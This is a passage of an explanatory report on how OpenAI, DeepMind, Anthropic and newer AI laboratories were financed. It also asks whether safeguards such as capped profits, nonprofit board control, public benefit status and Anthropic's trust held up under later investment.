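| Keeping up with Google (Musk, December 2018) | Billions a year | OpenAI |
| All the hardware needed for AGI (Sutskever, July 2017) | Less than $10 billion | OpenAI |

At the 2018 rate of giving, donors would have needed 200 years to provide OpenAI with $10 billion. The founders also underestimated how much money it would need. OpenAI spent about $17 billion on compute in 2025 alone.

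The near-term gap was much smaller. OpenAI spent about a third of Brockman's $150 million in 2018, and he wrote in his notes in November 2017 that more money would not have sped up the laboratory's work at that point. The founders changed its legal form because of costs they expected to face several years later.

Brockman, Sutskever and Altman disagreed about how much donors might give, according to a September 2017 summary by Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions of dollars. Altman saw a clear path only to tens of millions, though he said Karnofsky might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Karnofsky had made no firm commitment. Even the highest estimate was far below billions of dollars a year.

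### Musk's terms, Tesla and the search for investors

By the summer of 2017, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever all wanted some kind of for-profit company. They disagreed mainly about who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with more than half the shares and initial control of the board. He expected his control to shrink as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. In September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose.

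Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting the plan, but on 20 September they told Musk that it could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had influenced their decisions, so they wanted a company for financial reasons as well as for compute.

Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "essentially providing free funding" for a startup. Hoffman covered salaries and running costs while Musk withheld his money. Less than two years earlier, Musk had promised to make up any shortfall.

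Over the following weeks, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever tried to raise more money as a nonprofit. Musk told Brockman that Bill Gates had not even visited the office and that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw $10 billion. In January 2018 the founders considered raising that amount through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. OpenAI's safety staff worried about unintended effects, and Musk decided the offering would ruin OpenAI's credibility.

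Musk then argued that OpenAI should become part of Tesla, his car company. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, had sent him the reasoning. Karpathy thought that a new company would have to build a product from scratch, which would distract it from research, and that investors might push it in the wrong direction. Tesla already had a product and could use its revenue to pay for AI. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Sutskever had already objected that its duty to shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission.

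The founders had now turned down two possible sources of large funding, Musk's company and Tesla, because accepting the money would have meant giving the funder control over OpenAI. They needed capital but were willing to wait for better terms.

Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI announced that he would continue to donate, and welcomed new donors including Jaan Tallinn and Valve co-founder Gabe Newell. Brockman had told Musk a few weeks earlier that wealthy people had an "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments". By March, Altman was discussing limited returns with four or five large companies. In December, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years even if it grew fast. OpenAI ended that month with $18.9 million in cash, enough for less than five months at the 2018 rate of spending, so he must have been counting on money that had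 not arrived.

The company opened in March 2019 under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on investors' returns. Its first investors included Hoffman, previously a donor, and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures. That month, Altman told Musk that OpenAI was discussing an investment of several billion dollars.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, and the case reached trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reported that his lawyer argued OpenAI's leaders "stole a charity". Musk told the court he had been "a fool" to fund OpenAI. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure.

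Musk agreed that he had offered OpenAI up to $1 billion but said he gave less because he lost faith in the mission. He valued his cash contribution at $38 million, according to techyes' *I did say that i would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), and argued that his reputation and the name he had chosen also had value. Other accounts put his gifts at about $44 million, which fits OpenAI's figure of less than $45 million. He had earlier claimed $100 million and then $50 million, according to TechStory.

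OpenAI argued that Musk had agreed to a for-profit company and left when he could not control it. OpenAI's lawyer pressed him on whether he had backed away from his promise of funding (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, 2026).

The emails support parts of both accounts. Musk proposed a for-profit company in 2017 and withheld money during the dispute over control. But Brockman worried in his notes that November that Musk could correctly accuse him and Sutskever of not being honest about still wanting a for-profit without Musk. OpenAI published the fuller notes to show that the two men were still undecided and never accepted Musk's demand that they commit to the nonprofit. Both sides chose their quotations while fighting a lawsuit, so the complete messages are better evidence than either side's commentary.

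In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had brought them too late (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Altman had sent him a draft announcement of the for-profit company in March 2019, about five years before Musk sued. Because the verdict was about timing, it did not settle whether the founders broke a promise to Musk, or whether gifts to a nonprofit laboratory oblige it to remain a nonprofit.

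Musk's position was weak in any case because his donations gave him no ownership of OpenAI. The company later offered him shares, which he declined.

### Could OpenAI have stayed a nonprofit?

Donations might have paid for a slower OpenAI's research until around 2020, but probably not for a model like GPT-4 in 2023. Hardware depreciation from developing GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was well within what donors were giving. For GPT-4, it was nearly twice what OpenAI received in its best year of donations, and buying the chips outright cost far more.

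The founders worried that rivals could hire away their researchers if OpenAI slowed down. Karpathy also warned that if OpenAI fell behind Google and kept publishing its work, Google could copy the results and use them on far more computers. OpenAI would then be speeding up the competitor it was founded to balance. It could have published less, and Sutskever had argued since 2016 that it should become less open as AI advanced, but publishing less would not have raised the money for more chips.

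It is harder to judge whether public money could have paid for OpenAI, because the founders do not seem to have tried seriously to get it. In July 2017, Brockman listed a "government project" as a third stage, after the nonprofit and a for-profit company, with question marks for the date. Sutskever compared AI research to physics, which needs large particle accelerators. Governments spend billions on those, and the laboratories that run them do not have to make a profit. But accelerators take many years to plan and approve, and Sutskever wanted thousands of chips as soon as possible. Governments had also not yet seen a chatbot that might persuade them to spend that much. A large enough public grant was possible in principle but unlikely to arrive by 2019.

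Larger donations would have helped more. Karnofsky's possible $100 million would have covered about two years at the 2018 rate. The full $1 billion would have covered 19 years at that rate, or bought GPT-4's hardware with a little left for staff. If Musk had kept his promise, OpenAI could probably have stayed a pure nonprofit into the early 2020s. It would then have faced the same funding problem with much larger sums, as OpenAI spent $1 billion about every 11 days in 2025.

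OpenAI could also have earned money without investors, since nonprofits may sell services and keep the surplus, as hospitals and universities do. But it had no product in 2018, and it would have needed expensive computers to develop one that people would pay for. Selling access to a smaller model might have brought in some money by 2020, but OpenAI's growth would have depended on each year's surplus, while competitors could raise money up front by selling shares to investors who expected many years of profits.

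OpenAI could most easily have remained a nonprofit by working on safety, policy and experiments with small models, and leaving the largest training runs to others. Its April 2018 charter allowed for this, since OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about safety research, and $50 million a year would have supported one of the largest safety groups in the world.

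The founders decided against keeping OpenAI small enough to run on donations because they thought whoever built the most capable systems would have influence over AI. Open Philanthropy thought much the same when it chose OpenAI over groups that worked only on risk. If that view is correct, a smaller OpenAI would have kept its legal form but lost much of its influence over how others built AI. If it is wrong, the founders joined a race that donations could not fund when they could have kept an organisation that donors could support.

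## Laboratories founded with the money of a few rich backers

OpenAI asked rich people for donations, while the founders of DeepMind and Anthropic sold shares to rich backers years before either laboratory had a product. DeepMind and Anthropic soon needed far more money than their first backers could provide, and turned to large technology companies.

### What a rich backer offers

A venture capital fund invests other people's money and usually has to return it within about ten years, so its managers look for a product, a market and a likely buyer. Grantmakers don't need a profit, but they review applications, answer to boards and rarely commit money for more than a few years. Someone investing a private fortune can decide in days, wait as long as they like for revenue, and back a laboratory simply because its aims seem important.

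Anthropic benefited from patient backers. When Anthropic (2021) announced its first big funding round, of $124 million, Dario Amodei told investors to expect mainly research "in the immediate term". The round was about three times what 80,000 Hours estimated the effective altruism movement had spent on AI safety in 2019.

A backer may share the aims of a laboratory's founders but not their worries. Peter Thiel, who supplied most of DeepMind's first money, believed strongly in AGI. But according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), he told a conference in 2009 that his biggest fear was that the Singularity, when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, would take too long.

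Rich backers can also leave suddenly, as Musk did after quarrelling with OpenAI's founders. They can lose their fortunes, as Sam Bankman-Fried did in 2022. And if the laboratory does well, it will need more money than even a loyal backer can provide. It then has to find someone richer while it still has little or no income, which makes it hard to insist on conditions.

### DeepMind's backers and its sale to Google

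Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hodson reports that they first raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Hassabis later recalled in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and wanted the company to move to Silicon Valley, but that the founders talked him out of it.

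Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $600 million. Pulse found the main shareholdings in a British company filing. The list below adds Jaan Tallinn's stake, which he described while correcting a critic in the online exchange *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. He skipped the first funding round and invested in the next two.

| Shareholder | Share of DeepMind | Value at $600 million |
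|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund (Thiel's investment firm) | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk | 3.1% | $18 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | About 1% | About $6 million |

Founders Fund owned more of DeepMind than any one founder did, but the three founders together owned more than the fund. A DeepMind spokesperson told Pulse that the founders had always had a majority on the board. Musk and Tallinn, who both later funded work on AI risk, together owned about 4 per cent and could not have blocked a sale.

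Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Google offered to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. According to an article on the Oxford Martin School's website, Tallinn said this offer was a strong reason for choosing Google, though he added that he did not know the details of the negotiations. If he was right, DeepMind used competition between its bidders to get a safety condition that its small shareholders could not have imposed.

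Hodson puts the early investors' return on the sale at 5,000 per cent, which would turn Thiel's £1.4 million into about £71 million. DeepMind got an owner that could pay for years of research. Under Google it grew from fewer than 100 people to more than 500, and in 2015 it lost £54.3 million, 27 times what it had raised in its first round. It spent £44.3 million that year on pay and related costs.

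DeepMind's ethics board turned out to be a weak safeguard. Outsiders did not know who sat on it and could not judge whether it had any power over Google. The Oxford Martin School article contrasted it with the boards of other AI companies, which had a public presence. Lucid.AI, a startup in Texas, had named the six members of its board.

### DeepMind's attempt to win independence

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), they suggested several arrangements, including making DeepMind a partly separate company and giving it a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

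None of these structures would have covered DeepMind's costs. In 2016, running the laboratory cost about $250 million, not counting compute. An endowment that paid out 5 per cent a year would have needed $5 billion to cover that, more than eight times what Google had paid for the company. Costs kept rising after 2016, so the endowment would have had to be much larger.

Selling services would not have solved the problem quickly either. In its 2022 accounts, DeepMind described its turnover as payment for research and development from other companies in Google's group. An independent DeepMind would have started with its former owner as its only significant customer. It could have sold shares to new investors, but they would have wanted a return, and the founders were trying to escape corporate control.

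Google had little reason to keep paying for DeepMind while giving up control of it. It was covering DeepMind's large losses and hoped to earn money from its researchers, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, The Verge's account of a Wall Street Journal investigation. In late April 2021, Google ended the talks about giving DeepMind more independence. It reportedly told DeepMind that independence made no sense after everything Google had spent on it. Singh reported that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

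A lack of money was only part of the problem, because Google owned DeepMind outright and could have refused to let it go even if a donor had offered $5 billion. DeepMind's founders were in a much stronger position in 2014, when they could still have sold to Facebook or stayed independent. A binding right to leave, written into the sale, would have been more useful than an ethics board, although Google might have paid less or declined to buy the company.

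In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, under Hassabis. The new group, Google DeepMind, became central to Google's competition with OpenAI, so a separation became even less likely.

### Anthropic's first investors and the FTX stake

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic at the start of 2021. Tallinn led its $124 million funding round that May. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the nonprofit Center for Emerging Risk Research. The round made some of the main donors to AI safety shareholders in a company that trained large AI models.

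Anthropic's next round, announced in 2022, raised $580 million. Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also took part. Anthropic had around 40 staff at the time, so it raised about $14.5 million per employee. The total was nearly eight times what Open Philanthropy granted for AI safety that year.

FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic for a stake of about 7.8 per cent, according to a summary on the American Bankruptcy Institute's website. The investment made up 86 per cent of the $580 million round. Without FTX's money or more from other investors, Anthropic would have raised $80 million, less than in its first round.

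FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried's charitable giving ended with it. Anthropic was better protected than the charities he had supported, because it had given shares in exchange for his money. It kept the cash, and the administrators of the bankrupt exchange had valuable shares to sell.

In March 2024 FTX agreed to sell two-thirds of its Anthropic stake, 29.5 million shares, for $884 million. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment of Abu Dhabi, took 16.6 million shares for $500 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The trading firm Jane Street paid $100 million for 3.3 million shares. At about $30 a share, FTX's whole stake was worth $1.3 billion, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid for it.

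The administrators wanted to repay FTX's creditors, so they could not keep its Anthropic stake for a decade as a rich individual might. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market. Even if new share issues had diluted FTX's stake from 7.8 to 2 per cent, it would have been worth about $30 billion at that valuation.

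The sale also changed who owned part of Anthropic. The company had accepted Bankman-Fried as an investor when he was known as a supporter of AI safety, and within two years more than half of the shares sold were going to a buyer in Abu Dhabi. Founders can choose a sympathetic first investor, but that investor may later lose sympathy or become insolvent, and the shares can pass to someone else.

### When cloud companies took over

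Technology companies replaced individuals as Anthropic's main source of capital in the autumn of 2023. Amazon said in September that it would invest up to $4 billion, and in October Google, which already had a smaller investment, agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. The combined maximum was more than eight times what Anthropic had raised in its first two big rounds.

| Date | Investors | Amount |
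|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Tallinn and others | $124 million |
| 2022 | Bankman-Fried and others | $580 million |
| September 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion |
| October 2023 | Google | Up to $2 billion |
| November 2026 | Seven chip, cloud and technology companies | $26 billion |
| November 2026 | Buyers of new shares in the stock market listing | $91.6 billion |

The last two sums come from Anthropic (2026). The company completed its listing on 20 November. The seven companies included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom. The stock market has therefore become a larger source of new money than any single partner.

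Individuals could not have kept up with the cost of compute. The $704 million from the first two rounds would have covered about 20 months of Anthropic's compute at the 2023 rate of spending, but less than a week at the rate of late 2026. It was 0.5 per cent of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026.

Anthropic gave its new backers a financial stake but few votes. Amazon was likely to own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Most of their shares would gain votes if sold to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). Anthropic's founders negotiated much better terms than DeepMind's founders had, partly because several technology companies wanted to invest and none had to buy Anthropic outright.

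But the new money came with commercial conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. In 2021, Tallinn and the other investors had been willing to fund a company that planned to concentrate on research. When funding depends on revenue, research that delays a product can also delay the money for the next product.

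Anthropic also came to rely on the cloud companies to reach customers. EconoTimes reports that sales through the cloud companies' online marketplaces grew from 11 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47 per cent in 2025, then fell to 44 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. The marketplaces bill customers, take a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic.

### xAI, Safe Superintelligence and LawZero

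People who had warned about the dangers of AI founded three newer laboratories, each funded in a different way.

Musk founded xAI in 2023. He said its purpose was to understand the universe, and argued that an AI with enough curiosity would be safe because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. xAI is the closest of the three to an owner-financed laboratory, though outside investors put in $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

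Musk's SpaceX raised $85.7 billion by selling shares to the public in June, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That money also has to pay for rockets and satellites, but it gives xAI a parent far richer than any charity. SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors.

An owner like Musk can fund a laboratory through years of losses and can just as easily change its priorities. xAI's safety purpose depends heavily on Musk's theory of what makes AI safe, and people who disagree with him have little power to replace that theory.

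After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Its only stated goal is to build AI that can do everything people can without threatening them. SSI has no revenue and does not plan to sell products soon. Professional investors accepted that wait, which was once mainly possible for individuals. Three months after SSI opened, when it had ten staff, investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia put in $1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, according to *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

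The investors were betting on Sutskever's reputation, because SSI keeps its research secret. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) cites the data company PitchBook's estimate that SSI had raised $7 billion by July 2026, more than twice the total of those two rounds. Only 33 people listed SSI as their employer on LinkedIn. Secrecy protects SSI from imitators and from pressure to release products early, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing how much of its work concerns safety.

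SSI has also come to depend on chip companies. At first it relied mainly on Google's chips, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, joined the 2025 funding round along with Nvidia. In July 2026, after a rare look at SSI's research, Nvidia invested again, reportedly $5 billion. SSI said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). In late August, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 2026) reported that SSI's first model might be close.

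The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 as a nonprofit with about $30 million from donors, including Tallinn, Schmidt's foundation Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. Bengio wants to build what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own, and could check whether other AI systems' actions are dangerous. In January 2026, LawZero appointed a board that included the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

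LawZero doesn't have to make a profit for investors, so it can spend years on an idea with no commercial use. But its starting funds were less than 0.5% of PitchBook's figure for SSI, and less than the estimated cost of GPT-4's final training run alone. To try Bengio's approach at the frontier, LawZero would need support from a government, a much larger donor or a company willing to share its computers.

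### Did early backers make AI safer, or speed up the race?

Defenders of the early investors argue that someone was going to build advanced AI anyway. Google and Facebook were already competing for DeepMind in 2014. On this view, backing founders who take the dangers seriously gives those founders a say in how the technology develops and lets them study large models that outsiders cannot afford to train.

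Anthropic's early work gives this argument some support, because its backers' money paid for safety research before the company had a product to sell. By the time of the 2022 round, its researchers had worked out how parts of small language models produce their behaviour, developed ways to make models more helpful and less harmful, and released data that other laboratories could use for the same purpose. They had also studied abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, which is hard to do with small models alone.

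Critics reply that the same money funded another competitor. Musk owned shares in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and later started xAI to compete with OpenAI. The Amodeis and Sutskever also left OpenAI to start rival laboratories. Each of them could cite safety as a reason to start another company, and each time investors funded it.

Anthropic's own plans strengthen the criticism. The company was founded to make AI safer, but on Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, it now tells investors that its core business is building AI that improves AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. He also concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

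How much blame or credit the early backers deserve depends on whether someone else would have paid. Tallinn's 1 per cent stake in DeepMind probably made little difference, since he joined after the first round and larger investors were available. Thiel's £1.4 million was harder to replace, because few investors took AGI seriously in 2010, but he invested in the hope of faster progress. Critics who say that safety-minded people paid for DeepMind are therefore mostly wrong.

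The argument that individual backers made a difference is stronger for Anthropic. Tallinn led its first big round, and FTX provided most of the second, several months before ChatGPT made investors eager to fund AI companies. The Amodeis' team had helped build GPT-3 and might have found ordinary venture capital, but probably less of it or on stricter terms. By late 2023, when Amazon and Google were offering billions, a refusal from any individual would hardly have slowed the company.

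The backers could instead have given the $124 million to nonprofits, but the field was still small in 2021 and might have struggled to spend it well. Many of Anthropic's researchers also wanted to work on the largest models, which a nonprofit could not have offered them for long. Grants would have avoided creating a new competitor, but the field would have lost some of the research that only a company with large models could do.

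## Whether safety commitments survive later investment

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on four safeguards to stop investors from overriding safety commitments: a cap on investors' profits, control by a nonprofit board, public benefit status, and a trust that elects directors. Each later funding round brought in investors who had not agreed to these safeguards and whose money the company needed. OpenAI has since dropped its cap, and its nonprofit board lost its one public conflict with staff and investors. Anthropic's trust kept its main power when the company listed its shares in November 2026, but there is no public evidence that it has used that power against management.

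### Why a large round reopens the rules

Investors who have not yet paid can ask a company to change its rules. They can refuse to invest unless it does, pay part of the money now and the rest only if the company changes by a deadline, or lend money that converts into shares once the company takes a legal form they prefer. Earlier investors may also have to approve the change, and can ask for something in return.

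Founders can often keep a rule that investors dislike by giving up more of the company. Suppose a company needs $10 billion and investors would value it at $100 billion, including the new money. It has to sell them 10 per cent of its shares. If a limit on profits makes investors value it at only $80 billion, it has to sell 12.5 per cent, so the existing owners give up an extra 2.5 per cent of the company to keep the limit. Whether they will do so depends on how much they value the rule and how many other investors want to buy.

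A company that has already ordered its chips has less bargaining power with investors, because it must pay for them whether or not the funding round closes. Anthropic had $70.7 billion in contractual payments due in the year after September 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), but it had far more than that in cash. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and was less able to reject an investor's terms.

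### Capped profit

When OpenAI set up its for-profit company in March 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, and it expected to set lower limits in later rounds. Any returns above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

An investor who put in $10 million with a 100-fold cap could receive up to $1 billion. If the investor's share of the company's payouts came to $400 million, the investor would keep all of it. If it came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the $2 billion above the cap. So the nonprofit gained nothing from the cap until the investor had made a hundredfold return, which very few investments achieve.

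If the $10 million bought 1 per cent of the company, and later share issues reduced this to 0.5 per cent, the cap would start to matter once the company was worth $200 billion. By October 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion. At that valuation, the stake would be worth $2.5 billion without a cap. The cap, which looked almost meaningless in 2019, would give the nonprofit a claim on $1.5 billion of that.

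The nonprofit's board controlled the company, so investors could not remove the cap by voting. But the board could agree to change it in exchange for new money. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI's caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, the $1 billion limit in the example would double in about four years.

OpenAI capped its investors' profits and committed to paying any excess to its nonprofit. It removed the caps before any excess was due, so the commitment was never tested in practice.

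### Microsoft's money and the nonprofit board

OpenAI's second safeguard was control by the nonprofit's board, whose members, rather than investors, chose new directors. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Microsoft accepted these terms when it invested $1 billion in 2019. Later investments, including a reported $10 billion in 2023, brought its total to about $13 billion, 100 times what donors had given OpenAI in its first four years. Microsoft got a capped share of the profits, a licence to OpenAI's technology and a large customer for its cloud business. It had no seat on the board. The licence excluded AGI, and the board alone would decide when OpenAI had built it.

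Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, formally had no say in who ran OpenAI. But OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft could use what OpenAI had already built.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it.

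*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

Many of them also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The buyers had not yet paid, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he came back.

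The share sale gave staff a strong reason to want Altman back, but it does not prove they acted for the money. In their letter, they criticized how the board had handled the dismissal. The directors had given the public almost no evidence for their decision and had no successor whom the staff would accept. If the board had explained its decision and prepared a successor, it might have kept more people on its side, even with the share sale at risk.

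The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder vote overruled them. They gave way because they could not run a laboratory without researchers. Resource dependence theory predicts this outcome, because staff and Microsoft controlled resources OpenAI needed and could withdraw them within days, and the board had no reserves of its own to hold out with.

An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The crisis is therefore good evidence about whether a nonprofit board could remove a popular chief executive, but weaker evidence about whether the board could have stopped the release of a dangerous model, since employees might have reacted differently to a clear safety warning.

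### Investments that depended on a new structure

OpenAI's next large investors did not accept the old structure. The table lists the terms that the companies announced or the press reported at the time.

| Date | Main investor | Sum | Terms affecting OpenAI's structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft | $1 billion | Capped returns and no board seat |
| January 2023 | Microsoft | $10 billion (reported) | Capped returns and no board seat |
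| October 2024 | Thrive Capital | $6.6 billion | Investors could renegotiate or ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years |
| March 2025 | SoftBank | Up to $40 billion | The total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025 |

OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion in funding if it missed SoftBank's deadline, nearly 60 per cent of what it spent in 2025. It could perhaps have raised some of that elsewhere, but it would have been asking just after missing a deadline that every investor knew about.

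In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its company into a public benefit corporation and give the nonprofit shares in place of control. Former employees, charities and Elon Musk objected. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had more leverage because they supervise charities and could sue to protect charitable assets. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

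OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors owned the rest. The caps were removed, so the early investor in the example could now keep the full $2.5 billion, including the $1.5 billion that would have gone to the foundation. In return, the foundation held ordinary shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a right to more if OpenAI's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

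Microsoft, whose consent OpenAI needed, also got better terms. Its licence now ran until 2032 and covered models built after AGI. The nonprofit's board gave up its sole right to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any such declaration.

### What the attorneys general required

California's agreement with OpenAI lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the company. According to Stokel-Walker, it also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's conditions require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. OpenAI must also tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about major governance changes.

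The weak point is that many of the same people sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, but that for directors who also sit on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

Delaware required OpenAI to have, within a year, at least two foundation directors who did not sit on the company's board, including the safety committee's chair. The chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who once advised Open Philanthropy, joined that board in September 2026, a month before the deadline. He can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

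The chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal safety group. To stop a release, the committee therefore has to learn of a problem, disagree with management and act in time. It would face a real test if it stopped a profitable model that management considered safe while a competitor was releasing its own. The new arrangement would have done better than the board of 2023 if the model then stayed unreleased and the committee's members kept their seats.

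The restructuring is mixed evidence on whether investors decide an institution's rules. Investors forced a change of legal form and the removal of the caps, but the nonprofit kept control because two public officials could block the plan to end that control. A commitment was more likely to survive when someone outside the company could enforce it.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are now both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

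The law does not specify how much weight each interest gets. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no personal conflict and make a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. A board could delay a model for safety reasons or release it to keep up with a rival, and defend either choice as a reasonable balance.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026). Even if Twitter's directors thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, they could have felt legally bound to accept his very high offer. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests before selling. The status thus protects directors who want to give up profit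 for the mission, but puts little pressure on directors who don't.

Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance. In a private company, they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2 per cent. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2 per cent would be worth $30 billion, so the listing allowed many more shareholders to sue. Someone harmed by an AI system who owns no shares still cannot sue under this rule, and shareholders are at least as likely to complain about too little profit as about too little safety.

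Unless its charter requires more, a Delaware public benefit corporation can give up that status with the approval of its board and a majority of its voting shares, so whoever controls both can end it.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Listed public benefit corporations such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, so they are little guide to what directors will do with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. A good test would be for Anthropic or OpenAI to give up a large, identifiable profit for safety reasons and then defeat a shareholder lawsuit over it.

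### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic added the trust because public benefit status gives little guidance on who should choose the directors. It created Class T shares, which have no claim on profits but let the trustees elect some of the board.

The trust's power was meant to grow with time and fundraising. At first it could elect one of five directors, then two and finally three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It would get its last seat by May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic's charter therefore made new investment speed up the transfer of power to the trust, whereas investment in OpenAI had weakened its nonprofit's position.

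By 2026 the board had seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out who filled them just before the listing. Holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. Outside investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust could appoint four directors and had appointed three: Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan.

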